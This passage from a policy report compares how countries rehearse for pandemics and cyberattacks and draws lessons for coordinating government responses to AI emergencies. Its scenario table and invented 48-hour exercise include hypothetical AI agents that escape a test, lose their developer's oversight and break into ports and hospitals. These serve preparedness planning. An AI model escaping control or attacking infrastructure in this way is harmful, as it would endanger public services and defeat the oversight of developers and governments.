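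Restoring services too early can undo the rest of the response. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders relax containment before they have removed the threat, they will be back where they started. But waiting also does harm, especially when many organisations depend on the same few AI providers. Participants should have to say who decides that it is safe to reconnect, and on what evidence. If they haven't settled this, they may reconnect too early because a company complains about its losses, or leave a hospital system switched off for days because nobody has the authority to end the emergency.

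### Choosing scenarios without betting on one forecast

No exercise can cover every possible AI emergency, and organisers will be tempted to choose the one that seems most likely. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples of the risks of planning around a narrow set of scenarios. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners thought the country needed.

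They instead choose scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible. They take four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each combination. If several fit, they take the most severe.

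Cyber threats vary by whether somebody intends the outcome, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the system acts autonomously or a person approves the decisive step. The table uses invented scenarios to show how these combinations differ.

| Intended? | Access | Who takes the decisive step? | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Concentrated | AI system | A government's secret agent attacks foreign power grids without further orders |
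| Yes | Concentrated | Person | Military officers approve each attack that a restricted model prepares |
| Yes | Widespread | AI system | Criminals rent an agent that breaks into hospitals by itself |
| Yes | Widespread | Person | Many small gangs launch attacks with code from a popular model |
| No | Concentrated | AI system | An unreleased model escapes a test and breaks into another company |
| No | Concentrated | Person | An engineer approves a restricted model's faulty repair to a payment network |
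| No | Widespread | AI system | Thousands of companies' agents react to one fault and overload a shared service |
| No | Widespread | Person | Administrators in many countries accept the same bad advice from an assistant |

These scenarios would test different parts of a protocol. For example, attribution is central to the first, while the last has no attacker to find and the main task is to warn everyone who took the advice. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7's planned AI tabletop exercises centre on cyberattacks on banks, which would leave much of the table untested.

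After choosing scenarios, the team rates government capabilities against each one. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

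A government can apply different decision rules to these ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is needed, scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Its overall score is the share of scenarios in which it passes, so a hypothetical capability that passed in 21 of 28 would score 0.75. The team gives every scenario equal weight, so nobody has to estimate which is most likely.

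In the pilot, mobilising institutions and international joint action ranked highest under most rules. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, however, mobilising institutions dropped to 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models rose to 32%, the highest score. Coordination seems to be almost always useful but seldom enough by itself. Governments could therefore do well in an exercise that tests only whether they talk to each other, even if none of them could restrict the model.

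The pilot also suggests that governments can improvise better in some emergencies than in others. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those that a government could use without preparation was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyber threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. This is a reason to include at least one such scenario in a series of exercises, even if ministers are more familiar with cyberattacks.

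These numbers are weak evidence, since they cover only 13 of 65 capabilities and the team rated each capability at most twice. If no state has ever taken an action, a score for its effectiveness is an informed guess. The set of scenarios is also incomplete, because four classes of eight should give 32 but the paper counts 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team designed the method to set priorities for governments, and nobody has shown that exercises chosen this way prepare them better.

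There is a case for varied scenarios even without the scores. Differences within a threat class were about as large as those between classes, which suggests that one cyber exercise cannot represent all the others, though this finding is also tentative. The scenarios are also easy for allies to share in joint exercises, because they come from published sources and contain no secret intelligence.

### An invented exercise over 48 hours

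Suppose three states want to test a protocol for AI emergencies. One has an AI developer, another has a cloud provider's data centre, and the third has two large container ports. All details and results below are invented.

The protocol requires a state to notify the others within two hours of finding a serious incident involving systems abroad. Each state has a contact point and a deputy, and both companies have an emergency line. Participants do not touch any live systems during the exercise. For the first six hours, they work in real time at their usual desks, using their real phones. After that, they discuss their decisions while the organisers move the clock forward.

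| Simulated time | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Cargo systems fail at both ports, and logs show an intrusion from rented servers abroad | Does the port state treat this as an ordinary cyberattack, and whom does it tell? |
| 2 hours | A security firm finds signs of an autonomous AI agent but cannot identify its owner | How severe is the incident, and is this enough for an international notice? |
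| 5 hours | The developer tells its government that it has lost track of an agent during a test | What may that government pass on, and how soon? |
| 9 hours | An intelligence agency suspects a hostile state | Which actions can go ahead before the governments agree on the cause? |
| 14 hours | The cloud provider can isolate the servers, but a hospital booking service runs on them too | Who can give the order, and who warns the hospitals? |
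| 20 hours | Similar attacks come from modified copies of an open-weight model | What can the states do without the developer? |
| 28 hours | A fake video shows the port state's prime minister blaming the data-centre state | Who responds, and what can all three governments confirm? |
| 40 hours | The ports ask to reconnect, but an independent institute has checked only half the records | What evidence is enough to restore service? |

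The injects do not depend on participants getting earlier steps right. If the developer's government fails to pass on the news at five hours, the organisers supply it later so they can still test everything else.

Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* cites advice to judge an exercise by measures such as response time and correct escalation. In this exercise, the evaluators record seven results.

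| Measure | Target | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the port state first notifies another state | 120 minutes | 310 minutes |
| Contact points, deputies and company lines reached within 30 minutes of the first call to each | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Matching severity ratings | At least 20 of 24 | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Items on an agreed list that the developer supplies | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
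| Proposed restrictions for which participants can name the responsible official and the law | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Contradictory public statements | 0 | 1 |
| Services reconnected before the agreed safety check | 0 | 1 |

For the severity measure, each state privately rates the incident from 1 to 5 after every inject. Three states make three pairs, so eight injects produce 24 comparisons. The percentage of agreement needs some interpretation because, if international escalation begins at Level 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 matters much more than one between 1 and 2. All three states could also agree and be wrong, so the evaluators should compare the ratings with the facts the organisers wrote into the scenario.

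The most worrying result is the time to first notification, which was 310 minutes. The evaluators' notes are needed to understand the delay. Officials in the port state spent the first 120 minutes waiting for evidence that AI was involved, because they thought the protocol applied only to confirmed AI incidents. They then waited 130 minutes for a minister's office to approve the notice. They spent the last 60 minutes calling the number of someone who had changed jobs.

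The developer reported its missing agent before the notice arrived. If the port state had met the two-hour deadline, the developer's government could have started asking its companies about missing agents three hours before that report.

A shorter deadline would not fix any of these delays. The protocol should instead require a provisional notice when AI involvement is plausible, and let the duty officer send it without a minister's approval. Someone should also call every number on the contact list each month. The lower threshold will probably cause more false alarms, so the next exercise should include a port failure unrelated to AI, to test how quickly the states can rule out AI involvement and stand down.

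## How do countries rehearse together for pandemics?

Health officials facing an unknown disease can lose hours much as the port state does in the invented AI exercise, but they already have a written procedure to rehearse. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement, require nearly every country to warn WHO about outbreaks that could spread abroad.

Some joint exercises test whether officials can follow this procedure, and in others participants discuss whether it is a good one. National rehearsals, such as Britain's Cygnus and Pegasus or America's Crimson Contagion, mainly test one country's response.

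### How a country warns the others

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the rules in full. Each state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point sends urgent messages to WHO, collects information from hospitals, border posts and other ministries, and passes WHO's warnings to them. WHO has its own round-the-clock contact points, and both sides must confirm their contact details once a year.

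To decide whether to notify WHO, officials use a "decision instrument", which is essentially a flow chart. They must always report a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events of possible international concern, including those with no known cause, they answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
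3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Suppose a dozen nurses at a provincial hospital develop severe pneumonia and test negative for every known virus. Infections among health staff are a sign of serious impact, and an unknown cause makes the event unusual. The government therefore has to notify WHO, even though nobody has identified the disease or found a case abroad.

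| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| National officials assess a report of an urgent event | 48 hours |
| The focal point notifies WHO, once the assessment shows that the event qualifies | 24 hours |
| A state gives a first reply when WHO asks about an event it has heard of elsewhere | 24 hours |
| A state tells WHO about a risk outside its territory, for example after an infected traveller arrives | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
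| WHO's Director-General and the affected state try to agree on whether the event is an international emergency | 48 hours, after which the Director-General can proceed without the state's agreement |

The first two limits together allow up to three days, and the clock starts only when the report reaches national officials.

If officials have too little information to complete the flow chart, they should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. WHO generally may not share this information with other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. This makes it less risky for a government to report early, but its neighbours may hear about the outbreak later than they would like.

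The formal alarm is a "public health emergency of international concern", which the Director-General declares after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts.

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, amended the Regulations in June 2024. WHO lists the amended text as current since 19 September 2025. The amendments replaced "may" with "should" in the provision on states consulting WHO about unclear events. They made the same change to the provision on WHO sharing what it knows with other states when a state turns down its offer of help and the danger is great enough.

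Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate the work across government, because reviewers had found that focal points often lacked the standing to make other ministries cooperate. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

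The amendments do not bind the United States and a few other countries, which formally rejected them, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health security, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries. The South Centre considers the rejections misguided because, in its view, the amendments do not restrict what governments can do at home. Planners of a joint exercise may therefore find that two neighbouring countries are following different versions of the same procedure.

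### Exercise Crystal: does anyone answer?

WHO's office for the Western Pacific has tested focal points nearly every year since 2008. It skipped the 2009 exercise because the same people were busy with a real influenza pandemic. The region has 37 countries and areas, from China to small Pacific islands, and more than a quarter of the world's population.

WHO classes Exercise Crystal as a functional exercise. WHO staff send each focal point information about an invented event. The focal point has to assess the event, notify WHO by email and supply details for a notice that all member states can read. To consult another ministry, it can write to a WHO official who plays that ministry's part.

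The scenarios vary widely. In the 2017 scenario, a new influenza spread among cats and then infected people. According to WHO's *What would you do if faced with "cat flu"?*, the organisers wanted to see whether participants knew how to reach their colleagues in animal health, and when and how to notify WHO. In the 2018 scenario, described in WHO's *Exercise Crystal* (2018), someone released deadly bacteria at a music festival and other public events in several countries.

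The table gives results for six rounds, as percentages of the countries and areas that took part.

| Year | Invented event | Participants | Reached by telephone | Joined a conference call | Notified WHO | Contacted another agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New coronavirus | 28 | 29% | 29% | 79% | 64% |
| 2017 | New influenza in cats and people | 30 | 87% | 60% | 87% | 80% |
| 2018 | Deliberate release of bacteria | 30 | 83% | 67% | 87% | 53% |
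| 2022 | New influenza | 24 | 50% | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| 2023 | Radiological event | 33 | 61% | 94% | 91% | 52% |
| 2024 | Insect-borne virus | 35 | 60% | 100% | 57% | 66% |

Across all rounds from 2008 to 2024, WHO reached an average of 99% of participants by email but only 64% by telephone. Telephone contact barely improved, rising from 57% in 2008 to 60% in 2024, after 15 further rounds. These figures overstate how well the registered contact details worked, because WHO counted an office as reached even when it had to use alternative details. They also exclude countries that did not take part, which may be harder to reach.

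Other results are better. In 2011, only 5 of 18 participants notified WHO of the fictional outbreak, but in most later rounds more than three-quarters did. Attendance at conference calls rose to 100%. The exception is 2024, when only 20 of 35 participants sent a notification, although 31 supplied information for the notice to other states. It is unclear from the figures whether the rest decided that the event did not qualify or missed a step.

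Unfamiliar scenarios seem to cause the most trouble. In the deliberate release and the radiological event, only about half of the focal points contacted another agency, compared with 88% in the 2022 influenza scenario. The comparison is rough because different countries took part each year and WHO could see only what participants did by email. But a health ministry office plausibly knows whom to call about influenza and is less sure about radiation. If so, using influenza in every year's exercise will make focal points look more capable than they are.

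The most recent results show which countries took part, not how well they performed. According to WHO, Indonesia and 30 other countries and areas took part in an exercise on 3 December 2025 about an invented disease that passed from animals to humans and then between people. WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025) describes how they received information about the disease in real time and practised verifying it, assessing the risk and sharing what they knew with WHO.

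Crystal can reveal a dead telephone number or a missing notification, which nobody would discover in a discussion. But each focal point deals mostly with WHO, so the exercise does little to test how countries would help one another after a warning goes out.

### Exercise Polaris: can countries share people and decisions?

WHO designed Exercise Polaris to test this later part of the response, and first held it on 3 and 4 April 2025. It built the exercise around the Global Health Emergency Corps, which WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* (2025) defines as the experts in each country who work on health emergencies and the networks through which they coordinate. Despite its name, the corps is not a standing force that WHO can send abroad.

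The framework has three levels that each country needs: a trained emergency workforce, teams that can reinforce it or deploy elsewhere, and leaders in contact with their counterparts abroad. WHO encourages countries to "adopt and adapt" the framework, and national governments keep the final say over any response. Polaris therefore rehearsed common guidance, unlike Crystal, which tests duties that states have legally accepted.

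CIDRAP's *Quick takes* lists 15 participating countries, including Canada, Germany, Pakistan, Somalia and Ukraine, and mentions others that observed. WHO's slides, in IANPHI's *Global Health Emergency Corps* (2025), give a total of 17 countries, which may include some of the observers. Over 20 organisations and emergency networks also took part, with more than 300 people in all. The slides give three objectives: to practise sharing information between countries, to activate experts and reinforcements in a coordinated way, and to encourage leaders to decide on strategy together.

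In the scenario, scientists and a film crew find a well-preserved woolly mammoth in the melting Arctic permafrost. They also find a virus that The Independent's *WHO tests the world's pandemic response with fictional 'mammothpox' outbreak* describes as lethal, fast-moving and similar to smallpox.

The organisers gave participants enough data to model the outbreak. Each patient on a cruise ship infected two others on average, and the new cases appeared after eight days. Of those infected, 40% needed intensive care, and 80 of the 100 beds were already full. The slides then suggest testing what would happen if each patient infected only 1.4 others, or if hospitals added beds.

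If a hospital unit has 20 free beds and 40% of patients need one, 50 cases will fill it. Starting from a single infection, and ignoring recoveries, the total passes 50 after about 40 days if each patient infects two others, and after about 72 days if each infects an average of 1.4. Reducing transmission by this much would therefore give a country about a month longer to find staff, which is most useful if it knows whom to ask.

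The second exercise, Polaris II, took place on 22 and 23 April 2026. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that over 600 experts from 26 countries and areas took part, along with 25 partner agencies. This time the invented outbreak had reached 27 countries, and WHO had declared it an international emergency. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* describes how each country activated its real emergency structure to share information, align policies and bring in extra staff.

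PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) describes the two days in more detail. On the first day, national teams reviewed reports of the outbreak, opened their emergency operations centres and worked out which staff they lacked. On the second, they called up reserves, asked for help from abroad and joined a conference of leaders from around the world. According to WHO, partner organisations also completed a survey of what they could offer, which the organisers used to match requests with available help during the exercise.

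An exercise on this scale can reveal problems that appear only when many countries need help at once. For instance, a government may plan to borrow epidemiologists from a neighbour without considering that the neighbour could need them too. Exercises can also show whether national information systems can exchange data, which a Colombian official raised as a weakness after Polaris II. Paraguay's representative saw a need for earlier public warnings and more consistent surveillance in local communities. Brunei tested surveillance linked to its airport, then reviewed with neighbouring countries how it monitors travellers.

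These observations are useful, but they come from press releases in which participants and organisers mostly praise the exercise. WHO promised an after-action report on Polaris II with recommendations for each country and region, but does not appear to have published one for either exercise by early December 2026. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell how many requests for help went unanswered, how long decisions took or which countries struggled.

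There is also no clear case of an exercise changing a protocol. WHO says recommendations from the first Polaris shaped the second, and it has since set up HorizonX, a multi-year exercise programme. WHO also intends to add lessons from simulations to later versions of the framework, but experts finalised the current version at a workshop in Switzerland in autumn 2024, months before the first Polaris.

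WHO also runs exercises on single problems. One in Geneva in September 2025 concerned how countries would obtain and share vaccines, antiviral drugs and tests in an H5N1 bird flu pandemic. According to WHO's *Simulation exercise for influenza A(H5N1) response on access, allocation, and deployment*, it also covered the role of private companies.

### The Munich tabletop: is the alarm itself well designed?

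A focal point passes Exercise Crystal by notifying WHO on time, even if the notification system is badly designed. Senior officials are better placed than focal points to question the system, and a tabletop exercise gives them time to do so.

In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, held an online pandemic exercise with the Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on international security. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario and the discussion. The 19 participants included the heads of the Chinese and African disease control agencies, a senior biosecurity official from the White House, the director of WHO's emergencies programme and executives from drug and biotechnology companies.

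The story unfolded in short news videos, so participants knew only what real leaders would have known at each point. It began in June 2022 with 1,421 cases of monkeypox and four deaths in the fictional country of Brinia, where the disease does not normally occur. Genetic sequencing showed that the strain could resist existing vaccines. Brinia reported the outbreak promptly and welcomed foreign investigators, but no international warning had gone out. Participants discussed how anyone would recognise the danger at this stage.

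Six months later, the virus had reached 83 countries and killed 1.3 million people. One invented country, Dranma, had acted early and suffered far less than another, Cardus, which had kept its economy open and played down the threat. By May 2023, deaths had reached 27 million, and Brinian intelligence revealed that terrorists had engineered the virus with the help of sympathisers at a laboratory in a neighbouring country. By the final discussion, which was about paying for preparedness, the scenario's death toll was about 270 million.

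All the participants, including WHO's emergencies director, agreed that WHO's international alarm needed significant reform. At the time it could only be on or off, so a limited regional outbreak of Ebola would set off the same alarm as a global catastrophe. They also thought this encouraged delay, because officials who must choose between silence and a full alarm tend to wait until they are sure. Many favoured graded warnings, like those for hurricanes.

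The discussion also exposed a gap in responsibility for outbreaks of unknown origin. One participant compared WHO to a firefighter rather than a police officer. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating suspected biological attacks, but nobody could say clearly how the two would work together when the cause was uncertain. Participants wanted national plans to include "triggers", conditions agreed in advance that start a response before anyone is certain, and accepted that these would cause some false alarms.

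Dranma did better than Cardus because the organisers wrote the scenario that way, using an epidemiological model, so the comparison could not show that early action works. Participants pointed to similar differences between countries during COVID-19, which is better evidence. Yassif and colleagues also say that NTI wrote the recommendations afterwards, without asking participants to endorse them.

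According to NTI, the exercise was meant to draw senior leaders' attention to the need for better international capabilities. It did not test an agreed procedure between states. One of its proposals has since been partly adopted, as WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency" as a second level of alarm. But nothing shows that the Munich discussion led to this change, and governments had just lived through a pandemic that gave them much stronger reasons to act. The new level is also higher than the old one, so it does not provide the milder, earlier warning that would make it easier for officials to speak up before they are certain.

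### What an AI protocol could borrow

Exercise Crystal is the easiest exercise to copy. Its results suggest that confirming a list of numbers once a year is not enough, and that email gives a misleading picture of whether contacts can be reached. States with a protocol for AI emergencies should therefore test their contact points by telephone, without notice and outside office hours. An AI version should include unfamiliar scenarios as well as cyberattacks.

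The health rules for notification under uncertainty are probably more valuable. They start from an event's effects, whereas Gomez and colleagues' criteria for AI incidents start from its cause, the question that delayed the port officials in the invented exercise. For AI, states could agree to require notice of any serious, unusual disruption that could spread abroad, even if its cause is unknown. They could also copy the option to consult in confidence when they know too little for a formal notice. An exercise could then include one event that clearly requires notice, one that doesn't and one on which reasonable officials would disagree.

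The time limits would have to be much shorter for AI emergencies. Three days from first report to notification may be tolerable for a disease whose next generation of cases appears after eight days, but an AI agent could break into many more hospitals in those three days. No body equivalent to WHO could ask a government about a rumoured AI emergency and expect a reply within 24 hours, so states would have to create one or agree to answer each other's questions directly.

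The biggest difference between a pandemic and an AI emergency is that a pathogen has no owner who can restrict access to it. When a disease escapes control, governments can only slow its spread, treat patients and protect everyone else, whereas an AI developer can often cut off the system. Evidence is also easier to obtain in an outbreak, because a laboratory with a sample from one patient can sequence a virus without asking a foreign company for its records. Private companies mattered in WHO's bird flu exercise because they supply vaccines, drugs and tests, whereas in an AI emergency a company may control the system causing the harm.

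Open-weight models are more like pathogens in this respect, because nobody can recall the copies. Polaris would be a better guide for an emergency involving one of these models, since states would have to repair vulnerable systems in many places at once and share the few experts who know how.

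## How do countries rehearse together for cyber attacks and financial disruption?

Cyberattacks resemble AI emergencies more closely than disease outbreaks do. They can reach several countries within minutes, the attacker may stay hidden, and private companies own many of the systems that responders need to inspect or switch off. The European Union has a fairly detailed written plan for how its members should handle a large attack together, and it holds a major exercise every two years.

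### Three levels of response

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), or Cyber Blueprint, divides crisis response into technical, operational and political levels. It replaced a 2017 version. As a recommendation, it does not bind governments, but some of the duties it describes come from binding laws.

In the scenario of the latest big exercise, attackers hit ports and railways across Europe at once. A port operator would first report the attack to its national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. Each EU member state has at least one CSIRT, and the teams share technical details through a network as they try to work out what caused the incident and how to stop it.

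If the attack could become "large-scale", the CSIRTs network passes its assessment to EU-CyCLONe, a network of national officials who manage cyber crises. They work out the wider consequences, propose ways to limit the damage and brief ministers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the secretariat of both networks and keeps EU-CyCLONe's contact list.

At the political level, governments meet in the Council to decide matters such as a diplomatic response. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency can also activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the EU's procedure for crises of any kind. In its lighter mode, the IPCR provides joint reports on the situation. Full activation adds round-table meetings to coordinate the response.

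An incident counts as large-scale if it causes more disruption than one EU member state can handle, or if it has a significant impact on at least two. It becomes a cyber crisis if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously threatens public safety in several member states. An attack confined to one small country could therefore qualify as large-scale if that country cannot cope.

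The early steps are largely voluntary. The Council only encourages a government that discovers a significant incident to share the news, and each network decides for itself when to activate. Engineers can therefore start work without waiting for crisis officials, but those officials may start late.

Parts of the system are also unfinished. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale, so for now two governments may rate the same incident differently, as the states did in the invented AI exercise. The Commission should propose a shared set of secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the other bodies involved should agree on it by the end of 2027.

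| Level | Who works at it | Main task | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | National CSIRTs and CERT-EU, the team that serves the EU's own institutions | Find the cause and a fix | Cyber Europe |
| Operational | EU-CyCLONe | Judge the consequences and coordinate the response | Cyber Europe; CySOPex for officers; BlueOLEx for executives |
| Political | The Council, with the IPCR if activated | Take decisions that need governments' approval | Cyber Europe 2026, at least in part; BlueOLEx practises the link to this level |

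### Cyber Europe

ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes the eighth edition of the Cyber Europe exercise, which took place on 10 and 11 June and involved over 5,000 people. In the scenario, attackers compromised port logistics and navigation systems, halting cargo and nearly causing collisions. Cross-border trains stopped. Ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, hit transport authorities and ticket offices. The attack also exposed passengers' data, which activists used to spread disinformation.

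The exercise was the first EU-wide test of the new Blueprint, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). The United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part as partners. The players also had to follow ENISA's written procedure to call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that help with serious incidents. Under the Blueprint, the firms should start work within 24 hours of a request.

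Cyber Europe 2026 therefore tested an agreed procedure between states. ENISA promised after-action reports but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026, so it is unknown how well the procedure worked. In its announcement, ENISA did not say how long a notice took to get from a port to EU-CyCLONe, or whether ministers made any decisions themselves or had officials stand in for them.

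The 2024 edition, which covered the energy sector, is more informative. About 5,000 people took part over two days in June, mostly online and through their usual communication channels, so it was close to a functional exercise. The organisers used around 28,000 injects, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024).

ENISA's after-action report found that energy companies were good at reporting incidents to their national authorities, but the observers saw no evidence that they shared information with their counterparts elsewhere in the EU.

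The most revealing case was an incident at a gas storage site that affected two member states. The rules on cross-border reporting worked only if the authority that received the report considered whether other countries might be affected, and the observers found no clear evidence that authorities did this. Some CSIRTs did name other affected countries, but it was unclear how they had identified them. In a tabletop exercise, officials would probably have said they would warn neighbouring countries, and this gap could have gone unnoticed.

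The observers also found that there was no procedure for activating measures in a cross-border gas incident. Electricity was better covered because new EU rules for that sector set out how to involve the authorities in EU-CyCLONe.

ENISA's report lists eight improvements, each with an owner and a target date. All eight are about how to run the next exercise, for example by giving players more feedback and building a dashboard to track injects. None makes anyone responsible for writing the missing gas procedure. ENISA explains that in most cases it can only offer guidance, and that the organisations, sectors and member states have to make the changes themselves. ENISA can also let them replay part of the scenario to check whether a change works.

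In a survey that reached at least 64% of the players, 92% felt that the exercise had significantly improved their readiness. This is weak evidence that it improved their performance, especially since ENISA also found a gap between how prepared players felt and how prepared they were.

### BlueOLEx

BlueOLEx is a smaller exercise for the heads of the national authorities that manage cyber crises. Their officers take part in a separate exercise, CySOPex. ENISA's *BLUE OLEX 2023* (2023) describes how executives from all 27 member states practised the link between EU-CyCLONe and the political level.

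The following year's edition reused the Cyber Europe energy scenario, with technical experts observing, according to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024). This is a sensible way to connect exercises, because engineers first discover what they would know and when, and their superiors can then practise making decisions with that information. Organisers of an AI exercise could do the same by starting with developers' safety teams and government AI institutes and giving the results to senior officials a few months later.

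ENISA intended the lessons from BlueOLEx 2024 to contribute to the revised Blueprint, which the Council adopted in June 2025. The exercise may well have influenced the text, but the Blueprint does not identify any provision that changed because of it.

### Locked Shields

Cyber Europe focuses mainly on how organisations inform one another and manage a crisis. Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia organises, puts much more weight on defending computer systems under attack. The 2026 edition brought together over 4,000 people from 41 nations in 16 teams (NATO CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). The first edition had only four nations (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026).

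Each team plays a rapid reaction force that helps Berylia, an invented ally. Over two days, the teams face about 8,000 real-time attacks on simulated power grids, 5G networks, satellites and military systems. The 2026 edition added an election system. These systems exist only for the exercise, so the organisers can let attackers do real damage. A team that overlooks a weakness finds out when someone exploits it, which can't happen in a discussion.

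The Spanish Defence Staff (2026) put 186 people on its team, including soldiers, police and private company staff. Some handled political decisions, intelligence or public statements rather than technical work, and lawyers advised in real time on whether actions were legal. This legal advice is worth copying in AI exercises, because a lawyer sitting next to the engineers could check an order to isolate a server before anyone carries it out.

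Locked Shields, which is also a competition, gives people from different countries practice in working as one team, but the organiser's account contains no sign that it tests how governments notify one another. For AI, it is most useful as a model for a technical exercise in which responders try to contain an AI agent on a closed network. They could learn whether their tools work before using them on a system with real customers.

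### The ransomware tabletop in Singapore

The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which governments set up in 2021, has a more difficult mix of participants to manage, including victims, police forces, regulators and security companies. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise for it in Singapore, with Australia's home affairs department and the initiative's panel of private-sector advisers. About 20 government bodies and ten private organisations from Africa, Europe, Asia and the Pacific took part.

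*Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise* (Flores Bustamante and Vish, 2026) describes a scenario in which a criminal group attacks connected companies in several countries. In the first stage, participants discussed how victims report an attack and what the authorities do next. A victim then began to pay the ransom, which raised the question of whether anyone could offer an alternative or trace the money. In the last stage, the criminals sent the money to a web-hosting provider, and participants considered how to disrupt the services the criminals relied on.

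The organisers wanted an exploratory discussion and did not evaluate anyone, so the exercise did not test an agreed procedure between states. Its after-action report has three main takeaways.

Sharing information works better when it has a clear purpose. Companies wanted technical details that would help them block further attacks. Governments wanted early warnings, and several preferred to get a rough report quickly than wait for a polished one. The companies complained that different governments, and sometimes several agencies of one government, asked for the same information without explaining why. Busy victims then tend to disclose only what the law requires. One government said it had received much more useful information since it began encouraging interim reports.

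The second takeaway is that governments get more cooperation when they treat victims as people who need help. A company that fears a fine has reason to say little, so private participants suggested legal protection for information that victims share voluntarily. Victims may also not know that police sometimes have a tool to unlock their data. Many turn first to an insurer or a security firm, so governments need good relations with these companies before an attack.

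The third concerns conflicts between countries. One government may quietly allow a company to pay so that it can trace the money, while another tells the same company to break off contact because of sanctions. Flores Bustamante and Vish suggest that police forces use the initiative to discuss their priorities, but they do not give this task the owner or deadline that a corrective action would need.

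An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. In the invented hospital attack, the hospitals' government would want the attackers' account closed at once, while police in another country might ask for a few more hours to find the attackers. A coordination protocol should specify who settles this disagreement, and an exercise should test it by giving the developer both requests within a few minutes of each other.

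### The G7's financial exercises

Banks in different countries often depend on the same suppliers, so a cyberattack on one supplier can spread through the financial system. The G7 chose this problem for its first cross-border cyber exercise. According to Insurance Journal's *G7 Countries Will Simulate Major Cross-Border Cyber Attack on Financial Sector* (2019), published a month beforehand, the French central bank would lead the three-day exercise in June 2019. It would simulate malware infecting a technical component that much of the financial sector used. The participants would be 24 central banks, market authorities and finance ministries, as well as private companies from some of the countries.

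The scenario needs little change to apply to AI. If many banks used one company's model to approve payments, a faulty update or a successful attack on that model could disrupt all of them at once. The banks' supervisors would know each other, but they might never have spoken to the developer.

The G7 held another cross-border exercise on 17 April 2024, mainly to help the authorities communicate and coordinate their responses, according to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024). Finadium's *G7 conducts cross-border financial sector cyber attack scenario* adds that 23 authorities took part, along with private companies, and that the invented attack struck financial institutions and infrastructure in all seven countries. The scenario was demanding because no country could count on help from an unaffected neighbour.

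Finance ministers and central bank governors have also taken part in a G7 exercise. The exercise covered how members "will seek to cooperate" after a serious cross-border incident, according to a Treasury statement quoted in BloombergQuint's *G-7 Runs Cyber-Security Exercise as Financial Threats Climb*.

Very little else is public. The official accounts of the 2024 exercise give its purpose, its participants and about a sentence on the attack. No after-action report appears to be available for 2019 or 2024. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how quickly one central bank reached another, whether the authorities gave consistent public statements or whether they changed anything afterwards. They cannot even tell how far the exercises tested a written procedure.

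Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of weaknesses in the payment system would help attackers and news of a poor result could frighten depositors. But the G7 could still publish response times without naming countries, much as WHO publishes combined results for its outbreak exercises. The question of what to publish will come up again soon, since the G7 decided in October 2026 to hold exercises on AI.

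The financial industry was more open about one conclusion from its own 2024 cross-border exercise. *Financial sector calls for regulatory 'harmonization'* (Inside Cybersecurity, 2024) reports that an industry association named simpler, more consistent regulation as a major takeaway. Companies would have wanted simpler rules anyway, but the association's complaint about overlapping demands closely matches what the private participants said in Singapore.

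### Where cyber exercises stop

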